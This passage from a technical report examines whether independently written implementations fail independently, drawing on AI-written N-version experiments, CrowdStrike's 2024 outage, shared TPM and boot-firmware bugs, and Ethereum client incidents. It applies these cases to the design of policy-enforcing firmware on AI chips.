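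### The circle mistake and the ambiguous angle

Most of these shared failures come from using the wrong circle. Two of the launch conditions depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. The correct method is to find the smallest circle that contains the points, but many agents computed the circumcircle, which passes through all three.

The two circles can be very different when the points are nearly in line. For example, a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), but their circumcircle is centred on (5, −12) and has a radius of 13. If the limit is a radius of 8, the points fit, but a program that uses the circumcircle reports that they don't.

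A short test can easily miss such a mistake. A program that fails on 419 inputs in a million has a 92% chance of passing 200 random tests.

A second, smaller group of failures came from an ambiguity in the specification. Two conditions ask whether the angle formed by three points differs from a straight line by more than a set margin. If the margin is 10 degrees, a program can check either whether the inner angle is below 170 degrees or whether the outer angle is above 190. The two checks always agree in exact arithmetic.

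But the specification requires a comparison function that treats two numbers as equal if they differ by less than a small percentage. With that percentage exaggerated to 1%, an inner angle of 168.2 degrees passes the first check, because it is 1.8 below 170 and 1% of 170 is only 1.7. The corresponding outer angle, 191.8 degrees, fails the second check, because it is 1.8 above 190 and 1% of 190 is 1.9, so the function treats the two as equal. The reference program used the inner angle, so the programs that used the outer one counted as wrong, although the specification did not rule out their method.

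A FLOP cap could cause the same trouble. One engine might check whether the total has reached the cap, and another whether the remaining allowance has reached zero. If the numbers are rounded, the two could disagree about a training run that stops just short of the limit.

### What a vote removed and what it left

Ron and colleagues also tested majority voting in all 17,296 trios of their programs. The average number of failures per million inputs fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a trio. They call this the strongest evidence so far that N-version programming with coding agents is useful.

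| | Knight and Leveson | Cai and colleagues | Ron and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors of the programs | 27 students | 34 student teams | 48 combinations of AI agent and language |
| Programs that never failed | 6 | 30 | 27 |
| Inputs on which two or more failed | 1,255 | 57 | 429 |
| The same, if failures were independent | 127 | about 63 | 115 |
| Failures per million inputs, one program | 698 | about 1,390 | 387 |
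| Failures per million inputs, three voting | 37 | about 3 | 131 |
| Failures that voting prevented | 95% | 99.8% | 66% |

The AI-written programs were more reliable than the first group of students' programs when used alone but less reliable in a vote, because 18 of the 48 made the circle mistake. An average program failed 387 times. Of these failures, 157 were on the 419 shared inputs, and the other 230 came mostly from one very bad program. Voting removed practically all of the 230 but lowered the 157 only to 131, because 31% of trios contain at least two programs with the circle mistake.

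A vote therefore protects well against one vendor's careless engine but poorly against a mistake that more than a third of authors make. The Eckhardt–Lee model predicts this for difficult inputs, and the experiment measured how common such a mistake can be. All 11 accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex harness ran without a failure. A company that had picked one of them would have done better without a vote than the average trio did with one, but it could not have known this after 200 tests.

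If each vendor installs only its own engine, there is no vote, so the relevant figure is the 18 out of 48 programs that made the circle mistake. If 48 vendors had equal shares of the fleet and each used a different one of these programs, a policy that triggered the mistake would make 37.5% of the fleet fail at once.

### How far the experiments carry over

The programs were small: Knight and Leveson's ran from 327 to 1,004 lines, the Hong Kong programs from about 1,500 to 4,500, and most of those on the Online Judge were even shorter. Some parts of governance firmware, such as counting signatures, would be no longer than that. But each experimental program took one set of data and returned an answer, whereas an engine that tracks a training run has to keep its log consistent with those of thousands of other chips for months. Ron and colleagues warn that their result may not extend to long-running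 software that has to store state between inputs. The researchers also didn't change the programs once the million tests had started, while vendors would keep updating their firmware, and each update could introduce a new shared mistake.

The use of student programmers is a smaller concern than it seems. One of Knight and Leveson's participants had more than ten years of professional experience, and his program still shared failures with the program of a student with none. Professionals would probably make fewer mistakes, but it is unknown whether they would share fewer. Knight and Leveson thought that students' errors might even be more random than professionals'.

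The choice of inputs matters more. Ron and colleagues spread the radar points evenly over a square. Shape of Code's *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) reran some of the AI-written programs with points closer together, and the failure rate for three of them rose to as much as 3.9 times the original. It fell for the one Python program tested. A failure rate from random tests is therefore weak evidence about a chip whose customers run other kinds of work.

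An attacker would try to make the programs fail, which nobody in these experiments did, and the way failing inputs cluster would help. *Detection of Faults and Software Reliability Analysis* (Knight, 1987) includes work with Paul Ammann that mapped the failing inputs of some of the 27 programs. The failing inputs formed solid patches, so an attacker who has found one can usually change it slightly and still make the program fail. One patch was about 40 billion times as large as another in cross-section, and random tests would almost never hit the smaller one.

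Ammann and Knight proposed a defence that needs no second implementation. The system runs the same program again on slightly altered data with the same meaning, which may fall outside the range of inputs that triggers the fault. A policy engine could do this by reading log entries in a different order. The technique worked much better for some faults than for others, and it would not help if the programmers had misunderstood the rules.

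### If vendors use the same AI models

If chip vendors have AI models write their firmware, the results of Ron and colleagues suggest that even using different models would not make the engines' failures much more independent. Among pairs of failing programs, 65% of those from the same harness failed on exactly the same inputs, compared with 55% of those from different harnesses. The likely reasons are shared training data and models that descend from one another, though the experiment could not separate their effects from the difficulty of the problem itself.

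Ron and colleagues ran each combination of model and language only once, so they did not measure how alike two programs from the same combination would be. Such programs would probably be at least as alike as programs from different models. The models in the study, such as GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, date from early 2026 or before. Newer models may handle the smallest circle correctly, but a regulator should not assume that their remaining mistakes are more varied, because the Online Judge data suggest they are less varied.

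A regulator could at least ask vendors to disclose which AI models they used to write their engines, and treat two engines written with the same model as closer to one engine than to two. Having people write one of the engines would be safer still.

Differential testing could catch many of these shared mistakes before anyone ships them, now that AI makes extra versions easy to write. Suppose a vendor's engine contains the circle mistake and engineers compare it with other programs drawn at random from the 48, on enough inputs to include some of the 419. One other program would have a 64% chance of exposing the mistake, two would have an 87% chance and four a 99% chance. Differential testing does far better than voting because it needs only one correct program, rather than two, to produce a disagreement, though someone then has to work out which program is right.

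The same method could test the specification. A standards body could have agents write 50 policy engines from a draft and look for cases where the engines disagree. A disagreement like the one over angles would show that a rule needs rewriting. The share of engines that get each case wrong would also be a rough estimate of the difficulty function, though only for engines written by AI.

With a published specification and the same models, attackers could also generate 50 engines of their own and look for the cases that most of them get wrong, without seeing any vendor's code.

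## Flaws in code shared by many vendors

The programmers in these experiments wrote their own code, but companies often buy or copy someone else's, so one person's mistake can put the same bug in products from competing vendors.

### The monoculture debate

Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003), in *CyberInsecurity*, argued that Microsoft's dominance had turned flaws in Windows into a risk to society. By one estimate they cite, Windows had more than 97% of its market. Worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because nearly every computer they reached had the same vulnerabilities as the last one. Redundancy is a good defence against random faults, as with a backup generator, but extra computers are no help if one attack can reach them all. For that, Geer and colleagues wrote, people need more than one kind of computer. (The trade group that published the report had already warned about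 Microsoft during its antitrust case, though it said the authors reached their conclusions independently.)

Governance firmware would not need a worm to fail everywhere at once, because its operators would deliberately send each signed policy to every chip.

Bruce Schneier, who co-wrote the report, later listed flaws in the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that one operating system locked down by experts is safer than two set up by less expert staff, and that two systems provide very little diversity compared with the hundreds of varieties of potato in South America. His criticism holds for a determined attacker, who can write two exploits almost as easily as one, but it is weaker for accidents, because a bug in one policy engine stops only the chips that run it.

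Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called the conventional view of monocultures oversimplified and misleading. Their argument came out of a workshop for the US Air Force, which was about to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, separates three kinds of attack:

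- Configuration attacks exploit mistakes in how someone set up a machine. A monoculture helps, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and copy it everywhere.
- Technology attacks exploit bugs in the software itself. A monoculture makes these worse, because one exploit works on every machine.
- Trust attacks use one compromised machine to reach others that trust it. Diversity makes these easier, because the attacker has more kinds of machine to choose from.

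The workshop favoured going ahead with the monoculture, largely because participants believed, without data to confirm it, that configuration attacks were the most common kind. This argument is weaker for governance firmware, since a chip would leave the factory with most of its settings fixed.

Trust attacks are a more serious concern for AI chips. In Petrie and Aarne's design for a FLOP cap, each guarantee processor accepts the log that arrives with the data. Suppose vendor C's engine has a flaw that lets an owner understate the FLOP count. The owner could train a model partway on C's chips, then move it to A's chips along with the false log. A's engine would enforce the cap correctly except that it would start from a count that is too low, and no improvement to A's code would fix that.

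Birman and Schneider wanted to defend against technology attacks by combining a monoculture with automated diversity, in which a tool randomly changes each copy of a program without changing what the program does. For example, Windows Vista loaded parts of the operating system at unpredictable places in memory, so an exploit that relied on a fixed address would usually fail. *Diversity as an Enabler for Cyber Resilience* (2019) points out that an attacker then has to obtain and study the specific variant on the target machine.

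This randomisation would take little work to add to a shared policy engine, but it has two drawbacks. First, a failed attack usually crashes the program, which on an AI chip could cause a false lockdown instead of a missed violation. That trade is worth making when someone is trying to steal a model, but not when the attacker only wants to stop the chip. Second, random changes of this kind preserve the program's logic, including its mistakes. If the engine counts returning data twice, every randomised copy will too.

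Detecting a flaw or attack in one copy of a program can also help protect identical copies. *Application Communities*, by Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis, proposes having many copies of a program watch for flaws and attacks and alert the rest. Each warning would be less useful in a fleet with five different engines, because a crash in one engine may not indicate a flaw in the other four.

### The CrowdStrike outage of July 2024

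The best-known recent failure of shared code occurred in CrowdStrike's Falcon sensor, a security program that runs partly inside the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system. CrowdStrike updates the sensor's code fairly slowly but can send out new detection rules much faster, in data files that a program called the Content Interpreter reads. This split between code and rules closely resembles the one between a policy engine and a policy file.

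CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the failure through these steps:

1. In February 2024, CrowdStrike released a sensor with a new type of rule. The definition said each rule would have 21 inputs, but the sensor's code supplied only 20.
2. The test rules accepted any value for the 21st input, so the tests never exposed the mismatch. The first rules sent to customers did the same.
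3. On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule that required a particular value for the 21st input. The program that checks new files passed it, because that program also expected 21 inputs.
4. The interpreter looked for a 21st value and read past the end of the list. It had no check to prevent this, and Windows crashed.

Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimated that the update affected 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. The effects were much wider than that percentage suggests because CrowdStrike's customers include many companies that run critical services. A count of locked AI chips could also understate the effects if those chips did unusually important work.

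Windows machines without Falcon kept working because they had neither the interpreter nor the file. According to CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024), all Macs and Linux machines also kept working, as did Windows machines that were offline for the 78 minutes before the company withdrew the update.

CrowdStrike sent this update only to Windows sensors, so the Macs are not proof that design diversity works. Nobody learned whether CrowdStrike's Mac software could have read the file safely. The outage shows that a failure is limited to the machines that receive the faulty input. A second interpreter would probably have survived the same input, since the bug was an ordinary mistake that another team could easily have avoided. If every AI chip vendor has to apply the same policy on the same day, all their engines will receive the same input, and only differences in the code can protect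 them.

CrowdStrike could have prevented the outage without a second interpreter. Running the new file on one real machine first would probably have been enough, because the crash came at the next routine message from Windows. Customers could already keep some computers one or two versions behind on the sensor's code, but CrowdStrike did not stage the release of rule files in the same way. It has since started to do so, added tests of every new rule, and given customers more control. Engineers could easily repeat this mistake with governance firmware if they treat a policy as mere data and test it less thoroughly than code.

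Recovery took much longer than withdrawing the file. CrowdStrike and its customers at first had to repair machines by hand, and it took until 29 July for about 99% of sensors to come back online. A policy engine that crashes whenever it reads a bad policy could likewise leave a chip unable to install the correction, so the recovery code has to work without the policy engine. Designers also have to decide whether a chip keeps running when its engine crashes. If it stops, one bad file can halt the fleet, but if it keeps running, attackers will try to crash the engine.

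### How one bug spread through the TPM standard

A Trusted Platform Module, or TPM, is a security component that stores a computer's keys and can report what software the computer has loaded. It does part of what a root of trust would do on an AI chip. Several companies make TPMs as separate chips, and others build them into processor firmware or simulate them in software. The Trusted Computing Group, an industry body, publishes the TPM specification and sample code known as the reference implementation.

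The security company Quarkslab found two bugs, CVE-2023-1017 and CVE-2023-1018, in this sample code. (A CVE number identifies a publicly known security flaw.) Both are in a function that decrypts part of a command. The first two bytes of that part give the length of the encrypted data.

CVE-2023-1018 is the simpler bug. The function reads those two bytes without checking that they exist, so a command that ends early makes the TPM read whatever comes next in memory.

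CVE-2023-1017 is an arithmetic error in a length check. If 100 bytes of the command remain, the first two give the length of the data, which leaves at most 98 bytes for the data itself. The function reads those two bytes and moves past them, but it still compares the stated length with 100. A command with a stated length of 100 therefore passes the check, and the TPM writes two bytes past the end of the command.

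Quarkslab had set out to study virtual (simulated) TPMs after Windows 11 began to require a TPM. It found the bugs in Microsoft's Hyper-V, VMware Workstation, and libtpms, an open-source library used by other virtual-machine software. It also found them in a physical chip from Nuvoton. Google's virtual TPM is based on IBM code that a tool extracts automatically from the text of the specification. Quarkslab confirmed that IBM's code had the bugs too, so anyone who followed the specification faithfully also got the bugs.

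The same mistake had different effects in different products. VMware did not clear its memory between commands, so the faulty read could return part of the previous command. Hyper-V filled the unused space with zeros, so the read returned only zeros. VMware also set aside 65,536 bytes for commands that are normally no longer than 4,096, so the two stray bytes would probably land in unused space, while Hyper-V set aside exactly 4,096. Nuvoton's chip stopped responding until someone cut the power.

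So vendors that copy the same bug can still get some accidental diversity from the code around it. If several AI chip vendors copied a policy engine with a memory bug like this one, an attacker might be able to take over one vendor's chips but only lock another's. But a mistake in the rule itself, such as counting returning data twice, would affect every vendor's chips in the same way.

### Which vendors had the flaw

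Infineon, one of the main makers of TPM chips, was unaffected. CERT Coordination Center's *TCG TPM2.0 implementations vulnerable to memory corruption* (2023) collects vendors' responses, including Infineon's, which reported that the company had reviewed its code and tried the attacks. The attempted read produced an error, and the way the chip organises its data blocked the write. Intel and Microchip also reported that their products were unaffected.

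A later flaw in the same reference code complicates this apparent success for independent implementations. The code for creating signatures failed to check that the requested method suited the key, which could again make a TPM read past the end of its data. This time the flaw affected Infineon's older firmware, according to CERT Coordination Center's *Out-of-Bounds read vulnerability in TCG TPM2.0 reference implementation* (2025).

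| Vendor or project | The two flaws of 2023 | The flaw of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Infineon | Not affected | Older firmware affected |
| Microchip | Not affected | Not affected |
| Intel | Not affected | Unknown |
| Nuvoton | An older chip affected | Unknown |
| libtpms | Affected | Affected |

Infineon's two results show that a vendor can be independent of the shared code in one function and still be exposed to that code's flaws in another. A regulator therefore cannot classify a whole policy engine as independent just because it avoided one well-known bug.

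By contrast, an earlier flaw in Infineon's own method of generating RSA keys affected no other manufacturer's TPMs, according to Lenovo's *RSA Keys Generated by Infineon TPMs are Insecure*. Other manufacturers' TPMs were protected because they used separate code. Lenovo still described the scope as industry-wide, presumably because many computer makers buy Infineon's chips, so different brands of computer shared the same implementation.

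CERT coordinates the disclosure of security flaws, and its 2025 list gives the status of 75 of 92 vendors as unknown, including Nvidia, Google, Amazon and Huawei. It lists AMD as affected. These entries concern TPMs and do not establish anything about AI accelerators, but they suggest that a regulator could not rely on voluntary reports to learn which chip companies had copied a faulty policy engine.

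### One bug, many patches

The Trusted Computing Group could correct its own documents and sample code, but it could not repair the copies. In 2023, Microsoft patched Hyper-V and, separately, its open-source TPM code. IBM, libtpms and Chromium OS each made their own fixes, and Quarkslab expected VMware's fix a month after Microsoft's.

The fix for the physical chip took more steps to reach users. Nuvoton's *SA-003* announced corrected firmware and told users to get it from their computer's manufacturer. Lenovo, which used the chip in dozens of server models, first published *Nuvoton TPM Denial of Service Vulnerability* on 28 February 2023 and was still revising its list of affected products on 3 August. Some owners had to update the server's boot firmware before they could update the TPM. Lenovo told owners of four models to arrange a service call.

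The corrected firmware also lacked the security certifications that the old version had. A customer whose rules required a certified TPM had to choose between certified code with a known bug and better code without a certificate. Governance firmware could produce the same dilemma if regulators certify each build. (The danger in this case was modest. Many of the servers had left the factory in an older mode without the flaw, and cutting the power restored a chip that had locked.)

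Anyone coordinating a repair needs to know who has copied the code, but often nobody knows. CERT told AMD, Infineon and Nvidia about the new flaw in early February 2025, four months before publication. Its page gives 13 June as the date it notified libtpms, three days after the flaw became public. Windows got its fix on 14 October, according to Rapid7's *Microsoft Windows* (2025). CIRCL's *CVE-2025-2884 (GCVE-0-2025-2884)* (2025), last updated in April 2026, lists a Siemens industrial product as affected.

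Slow vendors pose a greater risk once the flaw is public, because attackers can use the first patch to find the same flaw in other vendors' products. Suppose vendors A, B and C from the earlier example all copied the same faulty engine. If they take one, three and nine months to patch it, the average chip is exposed for 0.6 × 1 + 0.25 × 3 + 0.15 × 9, or 2.7 months. But an attacker who needs only a few chips can target vendor C's for the full nine months.

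Copying code can therefore combine the main weakness of a shared implementation with the main burden of independent ones, because one bug affects every vendor and each vendor still has to test, sign and distribute its own repair. The advantage of separate releases is that a bad repair from one vendor does not break the others' chips.

A standards body for governance firmware could publish a specification and a large set of test cases but no sample engine, and accept that vendors will take longer to write their own. Or it could maintain an engine that vendors have to use unchanged, as the CHIPS Alliance intends with Caliptra. Each vendor would still have to install corrections, but the same corrected version would work for all of them without adaptation. Publishing sample code and letting vendors modify it is the easiest option, but the TPM flaws are a strong argument against it.

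### Shared boot firmware in PCs

PCs and servers have an even longer chain of suppliers. When a computer starts, its boot firmware prepares the hardware and loads the operating system. Much of this firmware derives from EDK II, an open-source project. Specialist firms adapt EDK II for computer makers, who adapt it again for each model.

In January 2024 Quarkslab disclosed PixieFail, nine flaws in the part of EDK II that lets a computer start over a network, as servers in data centres often do. The flaws reached products from several competing firmware suppliers. An owner comparing two brands of server could easily have thought their boot firmware was separate. Lenovo's advisory *Multi-vendor BIOS Security Vulnerabilities (February, 2024)* (2024) covers 24 flaws, including seven of the nine.

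A fix has to pass through every company in the chain, and each has reasons to delay it. An earlier advisory, Lenovo's *Multi-vendor BIOS Security Vulnerabilities (August 2023)* (2023), says that Lenovo combines fixes into as few updates as it can. This reduces testing and server restarts, which customers dislike, but it may delay a finished fix until the next update.

Suppliers in the middle of the chain may not know what their products contain. When CERT asked about the 2025 TPM flaw, the firmware company Insyde replied that its own code was unaffected, but it could not confirm this for versions that include a TPM built into the processor, because the chip makers supply that code. An AI chip vendor could be in the same position if it bought a network controller containing a policy engine from another company. A regulator would need a list of the components in each build, including the version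 of any shared code it is based on.

### How often operating systems share flaws

These cases show that sharing happens, but not how common it is. Garcia, Bessani and colleagues (2011) tried to measure this in *OS Diversity for Intrusion Tolerance*. Using about 15 years of reports from the US government's National Vulnerability Database, they counted the flaws shared by each pair among 11 operating systems.

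More than half of the 55 pairs had at most one flaw in common, not counting flaws in applications or flaws that an attacker could use only from the machine itself. Closely related systems, such as two versions of Windows, shared many more.

This evidence is encouraging for design diversity, and it comes from large commercial systems rather than student programs. However, the teams behind Windows and OpenBSD were not implementing the same specification. Policy engines would all have to read the same policies, count the same operations and exchange logs in the same format. Schneider's workshop report calls standards a form of monoculture because an attack on a badly designed interface can work on every product that follows the standard. The overlap in flaws would probably be greater between policy engines than between unrelated operating systems.

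Counts from a database can also miss shared flaws. The page *CVE-2025-2884* in the security tracker of Debian, a Linux distribution, notes that the copy of the 2025 TPM flaw in libtpms has its own number, CVE-2025-49133. CERT lists Infineon as affected by CVE-2025-2884 but not CVE-2025-49133, and the reverse for Red Hat. A researcher who looked for matching numbers would therefore miss that both companies had inherited the same mistake.

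The entries are not all reliable. CERT's 2023 page marks Nuvoton as not affected, even though Nuvoton published a fix for an older chip. It also marks NetBSD as affected, next to a statement from NetBSD that it is not. Errors like these can make the count too high or too low, but treating "unknown" as "no" always makes systems look more independent than they are.

Some failures may never enter a database of security flaws. CrowdStrike and an outside reviewer concluded that attackers could not exploit the bug behind its outage. A study of security flaws could therefore omit that outage, even though it was the largest false lockdown of recent years, or the closest equivalent.

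### Why famous failures are a biased sample

Companies write root cause analyses only for updates that fail, and the published accounts of the CrowdStrike incident do not give enough information to calculate how often the company's updates fail. Microsoft called such incidents infrequent, but neither company's account gives the number of comparable updates that caused no trouble. CrowdStrike had sent out four earlier updates for the same type of rule without a problem, but one failure in five updates for a single type of rule is not the failure rate of its updates in general.

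Larger outages also get more attention, which makes monocultures look worse. In the earlier example with three vendors, a shared engine and three separate engines both had an expected loss of 2% of the fleet per year. Suppose that newspapers report an outage only if it stops at least three-quarters of the chips. They would report one in 2% of years with the shared engine, but in only about 0.08% of years with independent separate engines. A newspaper reader would think that separate engines were 25 times safer, although the expected loss was the same. Separate engines would have smaller outages more often, but the public record would contain little about them.

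Rare large outages may still deserve extra weight, but famous cases such as CrowdStrike's, or Cloudflare's outages, cannot show how often shared code fails.

Researchers' choices about what to study add another bias. Quarkslab concentrated on virtual TPMs because it could easily watch them run, while the firmware updates it tried to examine for physical TPMs were encrypted. Shared code that anyone can read gets more scrutiny, so people find more of its bugs. A vendor's private engine may seem to have fewer flaws only because nobody outside the company has studied it. Attackers also may never have used a published flaw. CIRCL's record of the 2025 TPM flaw lists no known exploitation.

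A regulator of AI chips could avoid some of these problems by collecting its own data from the start. Vendors would have to report every policy update they install, including the ones that go smoothly, and every wrongful lockdown, however few chips it affects. They would also have to report which other vendors' engines contain the faulty code, as far as they know. After a few years, the regulator could compare failure rates for shared and separate code without relying on well-known outages.

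## Live networks that run several implementations of one specification

Some public networks already produce records of this kind, because anyone can count the machines that miss their turn. The most useful one here is Ethereum, a blockchain whose operators choose among several programs, called clients, that separate teams wrote to the same specification.

Every Ethereum operator runs two clients. The execution client processes transactions, and the consensus client exchanges votes with other operators about which blocks to accept. Operators can choose from five main execution clients and six consensus clients, written in languages from Go and Rust to Java and Nim. The ethereum.org guide *Client diversity* recommends spreading operators evenly across them and cites a 2016 attack as evidence that the arrangement works. The attackers made Geth, the dominant client, perform a slow disk operation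 tens of thousands of times per block. Other clients did not have the weakness and kept the network running while Geth's developers fixed it.

### Why one third and two thirds matter

To vote, a participant locks up a deposit in ether (ETH), Ethereum's currency, and becomes a validator. Ethereum divides time into 12-second slots, each with room for one block, and 32 slots make an epoch. If validators with two-thirds of all deposits vote for the same epoch, they justify it. Once they justify the next epoch too, the earlier one normally becomes final. This takes about 13 minutes, and reversing a final epoch would cost validators a large part of their deposits.

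A client's share of the deposits therefore determines how much damage its bugs can do. The cases below are based on *Diversity*, a chapter of eth2book, a technical guide to Ethereum.

| Client's share of deposits | If the client crashes | If the client accepts an invalid block |
|---|---|---|
| Below one third | The others still reach finality | The others finalise the valid chain |
| Above one third | Finality stops | Finality stops until enough operators switch or the deposits of the faulty side shrink |
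| About half | Finality stops | Two chains of similar size, each of which could become final in three to four weeks |
| Above two thirds | Finality stops and most blocks go missing | The invalid chain could become final in about 13 minutes |

The delay of three to four weeks comes from a rule called the inactivity leak. When finality has been missing for more than four epochs, Ethereum starts to drain the deposits of absent validators, until those still voting hold two-thirds of what remains. If a bug splits the network and a share *s* of the deposits follows one chain, everyone else counts as absent on that chain, and their deposits have to shrink to *s*/2. After an even split, each chain must drain half of the other side's deposits. If a faulty client has 60%, its invalid chain has to drain only a quarter of the absent deposits and would become final sooner, so a share close to two-thirds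 is almost as dangerous as one above it.

Ethereum has no good way to recover once an invalid chain is final. The other teams could copy the bug into their own clients, but this would penalise operators who had done nothing wrong. Or the faulty client's users could try to return to the valid chain, but they would lose part of their deposits through slashing, Ethereum's punishment for validators who vote for conflicting histories.

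Ethereum deliberately increases both the leak and the slashing penalties when many validators fail together, so operators have a financial reason to avoid the most popular client. Owners of AI chips would lack this incentive, and even on Ethereum it has not produced an even mix of clients. In January 2022, Prysm, a consensus client, appeared to run 68.1% of validators. Two years later, a bug in the execution client Nethermind took 8% of validators offline, and users noticed that Geth was running 84%, according to Blockworks' *Coinbase confronts client diversity risk following Nethermind bug*. The same kind of bug in Geth would have stopped finality immediately.

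### Prysm in December 2025

On 4 December 2025, the day after an upgrade called Fusaka, nearly all Prysm nodes became too slow to serve their validators. Offchain Labs' *Mainnet postmortems* describes the cause. Some nodes that had probably fallen out of step with the network were sending votes that referred to a block from the previous epoch. To check such a vote, Prysm rebuilt the other node's version of the network state by replaying old blocks. Some of the Prysm developers' own nodes attempted this more than 700 times at once for the same block and ran out of resources.

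Over the next 42 epochs, the network missed 248 of 1,344 blocks, and participation fell as low as 75%. Validators lost about 382 ETH in rewards. According to *How the MEV Supply Chain Reacts to Circuit Breakers* (Data Always, 2025), it was the second-worst day for missed blocks since Ethereum began to rely on validators in 2022. Finality never stopped, but it would have stopped immediately if Prysm had still had the share it held four years earlier.

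The recovery was quick because operators could apply the fix themselves. Less than two hours after the trouble began, the Prysm team told users to switch on a setting that was already in their software, and by 7:12 UTC participation was back above 95%. Governance firmware could hardly offer owners a setting that changes how the chip checks its inputs, since some owners would use it to get around the rules. The approvers would have to sign a repair first, so even a small bug could keep chips locked for longer than Prysm's validators were offline.

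The faulty code had run on Ethereum's test networks for a month without causing trouble, because it received too few of the votes it handled badly. Offchain Labs concluded that testers need misbehaving nodes on a network about as large as the real one. A vendor that tests a new policy engine on a small cluster could miss a similar bug, as could one that first releases it to 5% of its chips, if the load becomes dangerous only when all of them run it.

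Offchain Labs also worried that the outage had pushed its users to the rival client Lighthouse, which it wrote might now run more than 56% of the network, uncomfortably close to two-thirds. Most of the shift to Lighthouse seems to have come before the outage. *A Consensus Layer Client Diversity Snapshot* (Data Always, 2025) used records from a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators, and found no meaningful rise in Lighthouse's use in the two weeks after the failure. Over 2025, the share of slots whose validators used only Lighthouse had risen from 26% to 39%, while Prysm's had fallen from 28% to about 15%. Excluding slots in which the relay received no request, Lighthouse alone had 45%. All these estimates of Lighthouse's current share are above one-third, so a crash in Lighthouse would now stop finality.

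The relay's records also cover operators who use several clients for one validator, an arrangement closer to redundancy inside a chip. One popular family of tools splits a validator's work between several redundant machines. In 38% of a sample of slots from such validators, Data Always saw only one consensus client, which means that at least the machines that contacted the relay were all running the same program.

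### Two clients and the same old votes

Ethereum lost finality twice in two days in May 2023, for four epochs (about 26 minutes) on 11 May and nine epochs (about an hour) on 12 May. Participation fell to 40% the first time and 30.7% the second. Two clients, Prysm and Teku, were failing. Prysm ran on only a third of the network, so its developers could tell from the size of the drop that another client was failing as well.

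The trigger was again a flood of votes for old blocks. Such votes are valid, and some clients, including Lighthouse, routinely send them when their execution client stops responding. Prysm and Teku tried to rebuild an old state for every vote and ran out of resources. Lighthouse discarded the votes and kept running, which helped the chain recover without anyone stepping in.

Keeping every client below one-third would not have been enough that day. The thresholds work only if clients fail one at a time, and here a message that one team considered normal overloaded two other teams' clients. Lighthouse did better that day, but Offchain Labs explained that it would have made things worse if the network had split into many chains, because it would have failed to pass on old votes. Prysm kept track of those votes so that it could find the right chain in such a split. The two programs do the same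 job but fail under different conditions, which is the kind of difference that is desirable in Littlewood and Miller's model.

Users noticed little. Validators paid about 28 ETH in penalties and missed at least 55 ETH in revenue, a combined loss of less than 0.00015 ETH per validator. That was far too little to make anyone change clients, so short outages create only a weak financial incentive for client diversity, even when they stop finality.

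The 2023 fix checked most such votes against the current state instead of rebuilding an old one. Two and a half years later, a change to Prysm's code brought back much the same overload, and the developers fixed it in much the same way. This time, Teku and the other clients handled the load.

### Three clients with the wrong address

Ethereum's developers try out upgrades on test networks, where the currency is worthless. On 24 February 2025 they activated the Pectra upgrade on one of these, Holesky. Pectra required execution clients to recognise payments to the deposit contract, the program that takes new validators' deposits. This contract has a different address on every network, and three of the five execution clients, Geth, Nethermind and Besu, had the wrong one for Holesky.

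ETH Daily's *Besu Postmortem On Deposit Addresses* (2025), a summary of Besu's investigation, reports that the specification for this feature gave only the main network's address and that nobody had a way to compare the clients' settings. So when a block containing a deposit arrived, the three clients failed to detect the deposit and accepted the block, even though it should have listed the deposit and didn't. Erigon and Reth rejected the block.

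The three teams had not all made the same mistake. Besu fell back on the main network's address, while Geth's developers say in *Pectra Testnets Incidents Reports* that they had set no address. EtherWorld's *Aftermath of Holesky Testnet Incident* adds that some clients defaulted to an address of all zeros. Any wrong address makes a client overlook the deposit, so all three produced the same wrong answer. Brilliant and colleagues had found the same pattern in the missile-launch programs.

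The invalid chain came close to becoming final. By 22:44 UTC, validators with 65% of deposits had voted for it, and it then passed two-thirds and became justified with 71%. The developers of Lighthouse had already shut down their validators to keep it from going further. At 23:24 ChainSafe, the developer of the consensus client Lodestar, did the same with validators that held about 6% of deposits. In its *Lodestar Holesky Rescue Retrospective*, ChainSafe admits that all its validators had been using Geth and says it plans to spread them equally over five execution clients. It also suspects that an unrelated bug in Lodestar helped, because the bug kept 5–6% of deposits from voting while the invalid chain was gaining support.

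Six separately written consensus clients gave almost no protection because each relied on an execution client to check whether a block was valid. Separate policy engines would have the same weakness if they shared a library that counts operations.

Erigon and Reth had been right, but their operators had too few validators to run a working network. Three days later, only about 10% of deposits were on the valid chain, developer Tim Beiko said on a call recorded in Galaxy's *Ethereum All Core Developers Execution Call #206 Writeup* (2025). Validators who had voted for the invalid chain could not switch without breaking the rule against conflicting votes. The developers eventually asked them to break it together, and about 400,000 validators were slashed. Holesky reached finality again on 10 March, nearly two weeks after the fault, CoinDesk (2025) reported. Removing the slashed validators would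 still have taken about a year, so developers launched a replacement network, according to Beiko's *Holesky and Hoodi Testnet Updates* (2025).

The long outage then exposed other weaknesses, which differed by client. According to Seri-Levi's *The Pectra Holesky Incident*, Lighthouse normally needed tens of gigabytes of disk space, but some nodes now used more than a terabyte. Lodestar kept running out of memory. The Nimbus team saw neither problem but had trouble identifying which chain was valid.

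Nine days after Holesky failed, the same upgrade caused trouble on a second test network, Sepolia. In *Sepolia Pectra fork incident recap*, van der Wijden (2025) explains that Sepolia's deposit contract was unusual and emitted an extra message with each deposit. Geth expected 576 bytes of data, received 32, and began producing empty blocks. The Ethereum Foundation (2025) told operators of all five execution clients, this time including Erigon and Reth, to install a new version.

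### One settings file or five

Neither test-network failure could have happened in the same form on the main Ethereum network, where the clients had the right address and the deposit contract behaves normally. But AI chips would have settings of this kind too, such as the approvers' public keys, the servers that check a chip's location, and perhaps different caps for different countries. Vendors would probably test the most common setup best.

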